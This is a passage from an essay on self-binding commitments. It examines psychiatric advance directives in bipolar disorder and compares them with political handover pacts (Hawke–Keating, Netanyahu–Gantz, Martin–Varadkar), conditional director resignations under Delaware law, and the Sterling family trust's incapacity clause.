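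English researchers tested joint crisis plans, which a patient negotiates with the clinical team and an independent facilitator. Henderson, Flood and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, studied 160 people under eight community teams and found that the plans reduced compulsory treatment. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, tested similar plans with 569 people in the CRIMSON trial and found no such reduction.

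*Advance decision-making in mental health*, a set of proposals for law reform in England and Wales, attributes the difference to the clinicians. In the 2004 trial, the facilitator was a senior nurse whom most of the teams already knew, and most clinicians took part in the planning. CRIMSON's facilitators were more junior and did not know the teams, and many clinicians did not take part. Thornicroft and colleagues reported that some sites had not fully implemented the plans, and that staff had combined them with routine review meetings that did not actively incorporate patients' preferences. Patients did write plans, and *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*, a companion study, counts 221 people who completed one, about twice as many as in France.

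This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and a trial of 160 people can also get a good result by luck. The French trial also enrolled only people who had been compulsorily admitted in the past year, while CRIMSON accepted people with any psychiatric admission in the past two years and excluded current inpatients, so it probably had fewer compulsory admissions to prevent.

According to Tinland and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Molyneaux and colleagues combined the five most robust trials and found that advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. It reached no firm conclusion about symptoms or patients' relationships with staff. Trials in which health professionals helped to write the plans had better results than those that relied on researchers or patient advocates. One of the trials with advocates, a Dutch study reported in *Effect of Crisis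 Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014), compared plans written with an advocate, plans written with a clinician, and no plan. The later French result suggests that people other than clinicians can also help write the plans effectively.

We can learn little about self-binding from any of this. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) points out that the goal in these trials is to avoid admission, whereas people write self-binding directives to request it. If P's directive got him into hospital as soon as he started "bible-bashing", his admission would count as a failure in these trials. A newer English plan for a feasibility trial, *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024), has the same goal. The 2026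 report on Jessica does concern self-binding, but it covers one patient and has no comparison group.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 932 people who completed it and said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

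The researchers also asked people to explain their answers, and got 565 usable responses. Of these respondents, 463 (82%) were in favour, and 411 of them said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six said their thinking is still valid when they are ill. One of them enjoys being manic and gets a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment of mania as well as depression. Detention did not seem to put people off the idea, since 36% of supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents.

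The 77% figure needs some caution. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list replied, including carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British women. The question's opening, that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea, may have swayed respondents. A bigger problem is that respondents were asked whether an advance care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agrees with it, with no mention of detention. Someone who had written "keep me out of hospital" in their plan could have answered yes. Many of the written answers are clearly about people refusing help they need, so some respondents do support self-binding in the stricter sense, but this survey can't show exactly how widespread that support is.

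Ordinary directives are popular too. In *Mental Health Service Users' Perspectives on Psychiatric Advance Directives*, a review of earlier research, more than 60% of patients endorsed them in 18 of 23 studies.

### Dutch experience

Dutch law has long recognised self-binding declarations, but hardly any patients make them. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) give the best account of these patients' experience in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, and call completion rates "very low" without giving a figure. They recruited through psychiatrists at four large institutions but, despite considerable effort, could interview only seven patients with a declaration, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Several of the psychiatrists had written between one and four declarations in their careers.

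Many professionals have never heard of the declarations, and some who know about them think they take too much work. One patient was shocked at how long the option had existed before anyone mentioned it.

People who had declarations mostly valued them. One woman said hers lets doctors admit her even though she never becomes dangerous enough to be admitted under the usual rules. A psychologist described a patient who had asked for medication as soon as possible, because waiting could double the length of her stay. A policy expert said that simply having a declaration gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment outside hospital.

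There were failures too. One patient's declaration asked for medication immediately, but the outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it until a week after her admission, and she spent that week without medication. Another patient's sister rang to say that things were going wrong, but staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks the sister was clearly right. A third patient had asked for biperiden, a drug for the side effects of antipsychotics, to treat his psychosis. His psychiatrists gave him something else, probably for good medical reasons, and he said he was done with psychiatrists.

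The courts can also be slow. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, but the authorisation did not arrive within the expected three days. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), which compares Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, reports that authorisation can take over four weeks. Since people with mania often regain capacity in about a month, permission to treat a patient early could arrive as the episode was ending. Van Melle and colleagues want a judge to hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

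Even a quick decision would not make a hospital bed available. Scholten and colleagues report 0.34 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in the UK, 0.79 in the Netherlands and 1.30 in Germany. The people they studied worried more about beds in the UK and the Netherlands than in Germany.

All seven Dutch patients had chosen to sign a declaration, and three worked in mental health services, so they were likely to be sympathetic. The researchers may be sympathetic too. Gergel, Owen, Stephenson and Scholten worked on most of the studies of self-binding described here, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* states the conclusion of their joint project in its title. They may well be right, but evidence from people who started out doubtful would be useful.

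### The ethical dispute

Philosophers and lawyers were debating self-binding long before anyone surveyed patients. The 2023 review by Stephenson and colleagues covers 50 articles, the earliest from 1981, and only seven contain empirical evidence. The reviewers counted every reason an article mentioned, whether or not its author agreed with it, so their totals show which arguments get attention but are weak evidence of which are convincing.

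The most common argument for self-binding, made in 38 articles, is that it supports autonomy, because a directive lets a patient protect her settled wishes about her life from a temporary illness. Another argument, made in 24 articles, is that it promotes wellbeing or reduces harm, such as debts or a damaged marriage. Half of those articles cite earlier treatment, which might also keep the episode from getting worse.

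Opponents also appeal to autonomy, and 26 articles include the worry that self-binding reduces it. According to the review, the two sides mean different things by the word. Autonomy can mean that a person is able to do what they want at a given moment, or that they live by their long-term plans. A manic patient whom doctors keep in hospital loses the first kind and may gain the second.

Some writers compare a self-binding directive to a contract selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought void because the seller gives up the freedom that made his consent count. Stephenson and colleagues answer that this objection seems to apply only to directives that override a patient who still has decision-making capacity. If the directive takes effect only after she loses that capacity, doctors are not overruling a choice she is able to make. The comparison also seems exaggerated for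 a few weeks in hospital, after which she can cancel the directive.

That answer depends on doctors judging capacity correctly, and 18 articles raise doubts that they can. A patient might sign without capacity, or doctors might detain her while she still has it. The review recommends assessing her at both points, using a structured clinical tool and her own description of how she behaves when she can no longer decide. Doctors already detain people without directives, so mistakes made under a directive should be compared with the mistakes doctors make now. But under a directive they would act earlier, when the signs are fainter, which could lead to more mistakes even if each assessment is more careful.

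Relatives or doctors might also push a patient into signing. Ten articles raise this concern, and one survey respondent with a "very controlling" family was frightened of being committed to a plan forever. The usual reply is that a neutral person should help write the document. A Dutch psychologist described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians were meant to check each other's influence. Such safeguards should help against open pressure, but they would do less for a patient who agrees because she expects to need her psychiatrist's goodwill later.

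A more philosophical objection is that the later self may be a different person. Fifteen articles question whether a past self's wishes should take priority over a present self's, and some philosophers doubt that anyone remains the same person through a large enough psychological change. If mania changes Nora that much, her directive is an order to lock up someone else.

Some patients talk this way. One survey respondent wrote, "I'm a different person", but offered it as a reason for self-binding. The respondent can't have meant it quite literally, since nobody is entitled to sign away a stranger's right to refuse treatment. Even taken literally, the objection does not clearly favour leaving the manic Nora alone. Her episode will probably end within weeks, leaving the well Nora with the debts. If they are two people, one is harming the other, and the law often restrains people for that. I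 find it more natural to see Nora as one person whose judgment comes and goes. In that case, her regret after previous episodes is good evidence of what she values.

It can still be hard to say which of Jessica's wishes are authentic. When she is manic, she stops taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, because it makes her gain weight. When she is well, she thinks she should stay on it. Wanting to avoid weight gain is sensible, and mania seems mainly to change how much it matters to her. Her directive records that she prefers to be governed by the priorities she has when well, though it cannot prove that they are the authentic ones. Her preference seems enough, as long as people who value their manic selves remain free not to sign a directive.

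Patients can also change their minds for ordinary reasons and forget to update the document. Regular reviews are the obvious remedy, but one Dutch professional suspected they do not happen often enough.

Scholten and colleagues found that patients, relatives and professionals in the three countries rarely raised the problem of the two selves, although they worried about undue influence and capacity. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that the philosophers' more fundamental concerns therefore do not apply in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because people who have signed a directive have presumably resolved any such doubts, and an argument can be sound even if few patients have thought of it.

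### How far the comparison with leaders goes

The practical lessons carry over best to leaders. The English trials suggest that a plan may achieve little if the people who must act on it took no part in writing it, and staff on the Dutch ward could not follow a declaration they had never seen. A vice president or a board that first hears of a leader's letter during a crisis would be in a similar position. The leader would do better to write the letter with the certifier and make sure that several people know who holds it. Any approval the letter requires also has to come before the trouble that the letter is meant to prevent.

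Patients bind themselves mainly for their own good, and many expect to be grateful afterwards, whereas a leader who promises to step aside if he abuses his office is mainly protecting other people. He may never be grateful, so his expected gratitude can't justify removing him. The comparison works better for a leader who fears dementia or a stroke, because he may also want to spare himself a humiliating end.

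Psychiatric crises also tend to recur, which lets patients improve their directives. One Dutch patient said that she learned more every time she fell ill, and could name the drugs that suited her. Her sister had learned too, and spotted the relapse before the staff did. A leader's first crisis may well be his last in office, so nobody will have seen how he behaves when his judgment fails, and he will have no chance to correct a badly worded trigger. Cheney had already had four heart attacks, so he was unusually well placed to predict what might go wrong.

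Clinicians already have the power to detain a patient, and a directive mostly guides how they use it. Much of the ethical debate is about stopping them from using it too readily. A leader's subordinates usually depend on him, so his document has to give somebody a power they would otherwise lack or be afraid to use. Copying the psychiatric safeguards unchanged could therefore backfire. For example, two days' notice of an assessment, which protects a patient from a hasty doctor, would give a president time to dismiss the people assessing him.

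The most awkward difference between patients and leaders is their capacity to decide. Most supporters of self-binding in the survey assumed that a directive would apply only when illness had impaired the patient's judgment. A leader accused of misconduct can usually still make decisions, so under that rule he could cancel his promise. Holding him to it would mean overriding a competent person's decision, and this form of self-binding raises the strongest objections in psychiatry. Those objections are weaker for a leader, because the patient may lose her liberty and her say over what goes into her body, while he would lose a job he has no comparable right to keep.

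## Political pacts to hand over office

Healthy politicians sometimes promise to step aside too, usually to settle a fight over the top job. A prime minister may promise to hand the job to a rival later in return for his loyalty now, or two party leaders who need each other's votes may agree to take turns. The trigger is normally an election or a date, so nobody has to assess anyone's health. But the leader will be able to refuse when the time comes, and may well want to.

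### The Kirribilli agreement

On 25 November 1988 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, met his treasurer, Paul Keating, at Kirribilli House, the prime minister's residence in Sydney. Keating wanted to be prime minister and expected their Labor Party to lose the next election. Hawke thought he could win it, but he feared Keating would leave politics. Hawke promised that if Labor won, he would retire during the following term and make way for Keating. Bill Kelty, the secretary of the national trade union federation, and the businessman Peter Abeles witnessed the agreement.

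The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Bob Hawke vs Paul Keating leadership challenge ballot papers* notes that the exact terms of the pact are disputed. Hawke wrote in his memoirs, quoted in Rentoul's *Let me tell you what's really spooky about the Blair/Brown agreement*, that he would step down "at some stage thereafter". If that is right, Keating could not hold him to a date.

Labor won in March 1990. During the campaign Hawke had told voters that he would serve a full term, so he would have to break his word either to them or to Keating. In October Keating asked for a timetable. According to Dalgleish's *Bob Hawke* (2021), Hawke put him off, then told him in January 1991 that he was staying.

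Hawke blamed Keating's behaviour. In a supposedly off-the-record speech to political journalists in December 1990, Keating had said that Australia had never had a great leader and compared himself to the tenor Plácido Domingo. Labor History's *The fourth term* interprets one line, about leaders "tripping over television cables in shopping centres", as a swipe at Hawke. The speech was rude, but no account of the agreement lists Keating's conduct as a condition. Hawke added that condition afterwards and decided by himself that Keating had broken it.

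Hawke explained himself more fully at a news conference in June 1991, recorded in PM Transcripts' *Transcript of New Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (1991). He said he had intended to keep the promise but had "harboured some hope" that Keating would come to see that Hawke should carry on. In Schelling's terms, he was hoping Keating would release him from the promise. Keating did not, and Hawke broke it. Hawke also said he was best placed to win the 1993 election, which he may have sincerely believed. In a book of interviews reviewed by The Conversation, Keating claims that by 1989 he thought Hawke would not keep the agreement.

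### Why Keating had no remedy

No court would have ordered Hawke to resign. He also could not hand the job to Keating himself, because Labor's members of parliament, known as the caucus, elected the party leader. The most he could do was resign and support Keating. Kelty and Abeles could confirm what he had said, but neither had a vote in the caucus.

If the promise had been public, Hawke would have faced at least some embarrassment for breaking it. But Keating could not easily reveal it without showing that Hawke had misled voters in 1990 and that he himself had known. At the news conference, Hawke admitted that what he told the electorate "did not represent the understanding I had with him". He added that Labor would not have won if he had told voters they were really choosing Keating. The secrecy therefore helped both men before the election, but mainly protected Hawke afterwards.

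Keating also had to avoid ruining the party he wanted to lead. Rentoul quotes Graham Richardson, a minister who supported Keating, as saying that a challenger must damage the leader's standing with the caucus, but not so badly that the party cannot recover with voters.

Keating's remaining option was a leadership challenge, which he could have made without any agreement. The pact leaked on 30 May 1991. On 3 June the caucus kept Hawke by 66 votes to 44, and Keating went to the backbench. Over the next six months unemployment rose above 10% and Hawke's standing with voters kept falling. On 19 December the caucus voted again and chose Keating by 56 votes to 51. Caucus members knew about the broken promise both times, so it probably decided few votes. Their view of whether Hawke could win the next election had changed much more.

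Hawke therefore did leave during the term, as he had promised, but only because his colleagues removed him.

His promise gave Australian English a new expression, which Oxford University Press' *Kirribilli deal* (2013) defines as a usually secret agreement about who will succeed a leader. In 2002 Peter Costello, treasurer to the conservative prime minister John Howard, denied entering into "Kirribilli conspiracies". Yet he and Howard had discussed the leadership in December 1994, in front of the politician Ian McLachlan. McLachlan later reported that Howard had agreed to hand over after one and a half terms as prime minister. Howard accepted that they had met but denied that they had made a definite deal, so having a witness did not settle what had been agreed. Costello never challenged Howard for the leadership, and Howard stayed until he lost the 2007 election.

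Rentoul suggests that Tony Blair may have learned from Hawke's mistake. Blair and Gordon Brown met Hawke and Keating in Australia in 1990, and in Rentoul's view Blair never gave Brown a promise as unambiguous as Hawke's. Instead, he seems to have kept hinting that he might step down if Brown were more helpful. Such hints can give a leader much of the benefit of a promise, and nobody can later show that he broke it.

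### The Netanyahu–Gantz rotation

In 2020, after three elections in a year had failed to produce a clear winner, Benny Gantz agreed to form a government with Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to Globes' *Netanyahu, Gantz agree unity government*, Netanyahu would serve as prime minister for eighteen months and Gantz for the next eighteen. While he waited, Gantz would hold the new office of alternate prime minister.

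Many people doubted that Netanyahu would hand over office, so Gantz insisted on changing one of the Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution, according to the Jewish Journal. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the change on 7 May by 72 votes to 36 (Shlezinger and Roth-Avneri, 2020). The change was meant to put the handover "on automatic pilot" (Al-Monitor, 2020).

The drafters dealt with several weaknesses in Hawke's promise. The handover was public and set for November 2021. Netanyahu would then become alternate prime minister, and only Gantz could dismiss his own ministers. The Israel Democracy Institute attributed this detail to the two men's "complete lack of trust in one another".

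The agreement also penalized either side for ending the government early, which was the obvious way for Netanyahu to escape the agreement. If his side voted to dissolve the Knesset before the handover, Gantz would become prime minister at once and stay in office until a new government replaced him. If Gantz's side did so, Netanyahu would stay. The penalty was serious because Israeli coalition talks can take months.

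Yair Lapid, Gantz's ally until Gantz joined Netanyahu, publicly offered to help Netanyahu repeal the new law whenever he liked, which would have given Netanyahu another way out of the agreement. Even a promise written into constitutional law depended on enough Knesset members continuing to support it.

### How the budget provided a way out

Netanyahu did not need Lapid's offer, because under Israeli law the Knesset dissolves automatically if it does not pass a budget by a set deadline, and the penalty did not cover this kind of dissolution. The deadline passed without a budget, which triggered an election, and Netanyahu remained prime minister in the meantime.

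1. The government had until 25 August 2020 to pass a budget. The coalition agreement required one covering both 2020 and 2021. The Israel Democracy Institute explained that once it passed, Gantz was almost sure to become prime minister. No other budget deadline would fall before the handover.
2. Netanyahu refused to support a budget for 2021.
3. In August the Knesset postponed the deadline to December, in what the Israel Democracy Institute's *Passing the Budget and the Dispersal of the Knesset* calls the "Hauser compromise". The government survived, but still had no budget.
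4. On 2 December Gantz's party, Blue and White, voted with the opposition for a bill to dissolve the Knesset, as DW reported. The bill needed further votes to become law.
5. On 22 December a bill to postpone the deadline again failed. Israel Hayom (2020) names one member of Netanyahu's party, Likud, and three from Blue and White who voted against it. The Knesset dissolved at midnight, eleven months before Gantz was due to take over.

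Netanyahu denied planning this. *Netanyahu-Gantz gov't fails, Israel heads to polls* (Hoffman, 2020) quotes him saying that he and Likud had not wanted an election. He accused Gantz of backing out of a compromise at the last minute. Gantz did make new demands, including the closing of "all loopholes" in the handover, according to The Times of Israel's *Handful of rebel MKs surprise Netanyahu, Gantz with no votes* (2020). Most of the named rebel MKs also came from Gantz's party.

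But analysts cited in Scroll.in's *Israel to hold fourth elections in 2 years after Netanyahu-Gantz government collapses* thought that Netanyahu had hoped to use the budget dispute to avoid the handover. He had a motive, since he was on trial for corruption and GZERO Media's *Is this the beginning of the end for Israel's Netanyahu?* argued that he would be more vulnerable if he were no longer prime minister. The analysts are probably right. Netanyahu may have disliked the timing of the December vote, but he had agreed to a two-year budget in the spring, and his refusal to support one preserved his chance of avoiding the handover for months.

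The missing budget was a convenient exit for Netanyahu because he did not have to do anything. A vote to dissolve the Knesset would have recorded who voted for it, but without a budget the two parties could blame each other. The agreement appointed no one to decide who was at fault.

A rule making Gantz prime minister if the budget failed would have given him a reason to block it. Whenever two rivals share a task and one of them gains if it fails, that one has a reason to cause the failure. The drafters could have named a neutral caretaker instead. Gantz could also have insisted that the Knesset pass the two-year budget before he joined the government, when Netanyahu still needed his votes. Drawing up a budget that quickly in a pandemic would have been difficult, but Gantz would have had far more bargaining power than he had in August.

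Netanyahu remained prime minister after the election of March 2021, but in June Lapid and Naftali Bennett formed a government without him. He lost the premiership five months before he was due to hand it to Gantz, who never became prime minister.

### Two handovers that went ahead

Bennett and Lapid also agreed to take turns as prime minister. Bennett, who led a small right-wing party, went first, although Lapid's centrist party had more than twice as many seats. Lapid was to take over in August 2023. Their coalition lost its tiny majority in the spring of 2022, when members of Bennett's party began to defect. In June the two leaders announced that they would dissolve the Knesset themselves. Lapid became prime minister on 1 July 2022, nearly fourteen months early, and Bennett became alternate prime minister.

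Bennett and Lapid had agreed that Lapid would take over as caretaker if members from Bennett's side of the coalition brought the government down. Gantz had relied on a similar clause, but this time it worked. Bennett deserves some credit for handing over without a fight, but he gave up little, because he had lost his majority, an election was coming and he had decided not to run. Nobody knows whether he would have left as willingly on the scheduled date in August 2023 if the government had been stable and he had been popular.

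The Irish handover is a better test because the government was still working. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, rivals for most of a century, won almost the same number of seats in the election of February 2020. That June they formed a coalition with the Green Party and agreed that Micheál Martin of Fianna Fáil would be taoiseach, the Irish prime minister, until December 2022, when Leo Varadkar of Fine Gael would replace him. Martin resigned on 17 December 2022, and the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, nominated Varadkar the same day. The leaders had moved the date by two days so that Martin could attend a European summit.

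Martin could have refused to resign, but Fine Gael would have had good reason to leave, and without it his government would have lost its majority. By resigning, he became deputy prime minister and foreign minister, remained leader of his party, and kept a coalition partner he might need again. In January 2025 the two parties agreed on another rotation, with Martin going first and Fine Gael's Simon Harris due to take over in November 2027.

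| Pact | Handover date | Public at the time? | Next office for the outgoing leader | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawke and Keating, 1988 | None fixed | No | None known | Hawke refused in January 1991 |
| Netanyahu and Gantz, 2020 | November 2021 | Yes | Alternate prime minister | The Knesset dissolved in December 2020 |
| Bennett and Lapid, 2021 | August 2023 | Yes | Alternate prime minister | Bennett handed over early, in July 2022 |
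| Martin and Varadkar, 2020 | December 2022 | Yes | Deputy prime minister | Martin handed over as planned |

The Irish agreement looks stronger than Hawke's promise. It had a date, the public knew about it, Martin had another job to go to, and Varadkar's party could bring down the government if Martin refused to step aside. Keating could only resign, which would have hurt Labor but left Hawke in office.

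Netanyahu's agreement had nearly all these advantages too, and it still failed. Gantz's party could also bring the government down, but Netanyahu would then have stayed on as caretaker and had another chance to win outright. So it matters what happens to the leader after his partner leaves the government. In the earlier formula for when a promise holds, the penalty Gantz could impose was very small, and Netanyahu's gain from staying was unusually large.

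### How much four cases can prove

These pacts offer little evidence about why leaders hand over office, because there are fewer pacts than differences between them. Martin may have handed over because of the fixed date, the threat from Fine Gael, the job waiting for him or his own sense of honour, and one Irish handover is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

The famous pacts are a poor sample. People know about the Kirribilli agreement because Hawke broke his word and someone leaked it. If a prime minister makes a secret promise to a colleague and keeps it, the public sees an ordinary retirement. Secret pacts may therefore be more reliable than they look. Public rotation agreements have the opposite bias, because some politicians who would never hand over office probably refuse to sign one.

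Another Israeli case suggests that detailed law is not always necessary. Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Shamir formed a unity government in 1984 and agreed that Peres would be prime minister first. He handed over to Shamir in October 1986, although no special Basic Law required it. Gantz had far more legal protection but never became prime minister. That may be because Netanyahu was a less trustworthy partner, which was why Gantz demanded the protection. Simply counting which pacts were kept could therefore make detailed contracts look harmful, because people mostly write them for the rivals they trust least.

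There seems to be no systematic study of how often rotation agreements hold, but researchers know more about presidents with constitutional term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) found that since 2000 at least a third of presidents who reached the end of their permitted time had tried to stay longer. Most of them tried to amend the constitution instead of openly defying it. This is only indirect evidence about personal promises, because term limits are usually written by other people. Still, the avoidance of open defiance fits what Netanyahu did. He never announced that he would break the agreement, and the law on budgets ended his government.

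All four pacts also had an easier trigger than a finding of misconduct. Martin could leave on the agreed date with his reputation intact, but a leader accused of abusing his power could not. Hawke's trigger was an undisputed election victory, and he still stayed, citing one after-dinner speech as his reason.

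## Conditional resignations and incapacity clauses in companies

Company directors and owners can bind themselves more firmly than Hawke could, because courts will enforce some of the resignations and trust clauses they sign. Keating could not have gone to court to make Hawke resign. The effect of a company resignation or trust clause depends on its wording and on who controls the votes.

### A resignation that depends on a vote

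Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the default rule for board elections is plurality voting, under which the candidates with the most votes win. Most of these elections have only as many candidates as seats, so a director can win with a single vote even if every other stockholder withholds support.

In the mid-2000s, pension funds and other investors pressed companies to require directors to win a majority of votes rather than a plurality. But a Delaware director who fails to win re-election keeps his seat until he resigns or is replaced or removed. One remedy was to make directors promise to resign if they lost. Pfizer adopted such a policy in about 2005, though it let the board decide whether to accept the resignation.

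McBride and Bissell (2006), in *Delaware's Flexible Approach to Majority Voting for Directors*, wrote that there was some doubt about whether a director's resignation could take effect at a future time, or be irrevocable before the company received it. They cited *Dillon v. Berg*, a 1971 case about a director who had secretly signed an undated resignation and given it to the chief executive. The court held that the letter had no effect, because it would have let the chief executive remove a director. In an older Delaware case, quoted in Cetient's *Young v. Janas*, the court thought a director had avoided any effect of his resignation by withdrawing it before the company acted on it.

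In June 2005, two investor bodies asked Delaware to make majority voting the default. The committee of lawyers that usually recommends changes to the state's corporation law declined, but it proposed amendments to help companies that wanted majority voting. One of these amendments is now part of section 141(b). Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a director's resignation can take effect at a later date or when a stated event happens. A resignation conditional on the director failing to receive a specified vote for re-election "may provide that it is irrevocable".

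Under the exception, a director who lost an election could no longer try to stay by arguing that his advance agreement to resign had never been valid. The exception was written for elections and did not cover other triggers.

A director might sign a resignation that takes effect if two doctors find him incapable, or if he breaks a particular company rule. Section 141(b) seems to allow this, but it lets him make a resignation irrevocable only if it is conditioned on his losing a vote. A court would therefore probably let him withdraw the letter at any time before the event. He could sign a separate contract promising not to withdraw it, but it is hard to predict whether a court would enforce that contract by removing him from the board. The Code of the District of Columbia's *§ 29–306.07. Resignation of directors* contains the same narrow exception, so the gap is not unique to Delaware.

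Elsewhere in the same section, Delaware's legislature has been cautious about advance commitments. A director can consent now to a board decision that takes effect when an event occurs, but the event must occur within 60 days, and the director can revoke consent until then.

*Dillon v. Berg* also suggests that a director who wants his resignation to take effect should write the condition into it and deliver it to the company, rather than leave a secret letter with an ally, as Cheney did.

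A chief executive is an officer of the company and usually also a director. If his conditional resignation covers only his board seat, he can lose the seat and still run the company until the board dismisses him. Delaware's section on officers provides only that they may resign at any time on written notice, and it has no equivalent of the exception for lost votes.

### What happens to directors who lose

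Directors very rarely lose shareholder votes. Their average support in 2026 was 95% in the Russell 3000, an index of large and mid-sized American companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). A partial count for the year by Boardroom Alpha (2026), a data company, found 18 directors who received less than half the vote in 8,167 elections. The lowest support, 16%, went to a director of the manufacturer Jabil who was also chairman and chief executive of another company.

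Most directors who fail to win majority support stay on the board. *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority Support* (Rourke, Wenger and Wendt, 2026) gives figures from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, for elections in the first half of each year.

| Year | Directors without a majority | Resigned and left | Board rejected the resignation | Neither |
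|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 93 | 11 | 13 | 69 |
| 2024 | 69 | 9 | 9 | 51 |
| 2025 | 72 | 7 | 6 | 59 |

Over the three years, 27 of the 234 losing directors (about 12%) left. In an earlier count, Posner (2016) reported that 40 of the 44 directors who had lost at Russell 3000 companies that year still held their seats at the end of October.

These figures make conditional resignations look weaker than they are, because most of the losing directors had never promised to resign. In 2025, 50 of the 72 sat on boards that used plurality voting and had no resignation policy. A fairer measure counts only the cases in which a director either left or had his resignation rejected. In those cases, 27 directors left and 28 had their resignations rejected. Rourke and colleagues write that boards reject the vast majority of resignations, but their own numbers don't support that. Boards at Russell 3000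 companies did reject a larger share. Over the same three years, 9 of their directors left and 19 had their resignations rejected.

A policy might also work without anyone resigning. *Does Majority Voting Improve Board Accountability* reports that directors at companies with majority voting fail to win a majority even less often than those at companies with plurality voting. Perhaps those boards work harder to satisfy investors before the vote. McBride and Bissell reported a less encouraging possibility, that investors become reluctant to vote against anyone once the vote has consequences. A stockholder might withhold his vote to rebuke a director for missing meetings, but not if the director would lose his seat. Better-run companies may also have adopted majority voting sooner.

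### The board that said no

The best-known dispute over a rejected resignation concerned Axcelis Technologies, a Delaware company. Board policy required any director with more votes withheld than in favour to offer to resign, and the board would then decide whether to accept. At the 2008 annual meeting, all three directors seeking re-election failed this test and offered to resign. Haas recounts in *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Majority Voting Standards in Director Elections* that the board rejected the resignations, noting that one of the three was the lead independent director and that each sat on important committees.

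A pension fund that owned Axcelis shares asked to inspect the company's records to investigate whether the directors had breached their duties. The company refused, and the fund sued and lost. In August 2010 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision, agreeing that refusing the resignations was not in itself a credible reason to suspect the directors of merely protecting their seats. The fund had also argued that the board needed a "compelling justification", a test Delaware courts apply when a board interferes with a stockholder vote. The court declined to apply that test because the fund had to show a proper purpose for seeing the records.

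The court said stockholders could still ask for records to judge whether a director was suitable to serve, and a board's refusal to accept a losing director's resignation would help to justify the request. It reasoned that Axcelis's board had given itself the power to override the stockholders and should answer for using it. Haas found this a little hard on the board, since the stockholders had a right only to a plurality vote and the resignation policy was the board's own idea. Richards, Layton & Finger's *City of Westland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Axcelis Technologies, Inc* (2010) explains that a stockholder must still show, among other things, that he needs the documents to judge the director's suitability.

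The likely consequence of refusing a director's resignation is a lawsuit over documents. This may make a board more careful about how it reaches its decision, but the director remains on the board.

A vote count is an excellent trigger because hardly anyone can dispute it. Axcelis's policy lost that advantage by letting the losing directors' colleagues decide whether to accept the resignations. The letters of Paul VI and John Paul II had a similar weakness because senior cardinals had to accept the resignation. Under Section 141(b), a company could avoid this with irrevocable resignations that take effect without acceptance. But as McBride and Bissell noted, an irrevocable resignation can also require the board's acceptance, so the board can still refuse it even though the director cannot withdraw it.

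Investors seem content to leave boards this discretion. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, reports that proposals to make losing directors leave within nine months won only 14.8% of the vote on average. There is a case for some flexibility, because investors sometimes vote against a director to protest something the whole board did, and he may be the one they would most like to keep. But the board could reappoint him after he left, which would at least force it to defend the choice in public.

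### The Sterling family trust

Donald Sterling lost control of the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team through a clause about his health that he had agreed to years earlier. He and his wife, Rochelle, set up a family trust in 1998. Both were trustees, responsible for managing the trust's property for its beneficiaries. The trust came to own the team, through a corporation, along with real estate worth about $2.5 billion.

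The California Court of Appeal's *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015) quotes the trust's incapacity clause, under which anyone who became incapacitated would cease to be a trustee. A person counted as incapacitated if two licensed physicians examined him and certified it in writing. Both physicians had to assess capacity regularly in their work, and neither could be related by blood or marriage to any trustee or beneficiary. The clause also adopted the criteria in California's Probate Code. These require a deficit in a mental function, such as memory or reasoning, that bears on the decision in question, so a diagnosis alone is not enough.

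In April 2014 a recording of Sterling making racist remarks became public. The National Basketball Association (NBA) fined him $2.5 million, banned him for life and set about ending the family's ownership of the team. Sponsors threatened to leave, and the team's interim chief executive feared a "death spiral" in which the coach, players and fans would leave too.

1. On 19 May a neurologist, Meril Sue Platzer, examined Sterling. He could not spell "world" backwards, and after subtracting 7 from 100 he could not subtract 7 again. A brain scan indicated Alzheimer's disease. A geriatric psychiatrist, James Spar, also examined him and found him unfit to act as trustee. Spar had helped to write the state's criteria for capacity.
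2. On 22 May Sterling signed a letter authorizing Rochelle to negotiate a sale.
3. On 28 May he agreed to an offer of $2 billion from Steve Ballmer and congratulated Rochelle on it. She signed a binding agreement the next day, but he refused to sign and promised to sue.
4. Rochelle removed him as trustee, relying on the two doctors' findings.
5. On 9 June Sterling wrote to her that he was revoking the whole trust.
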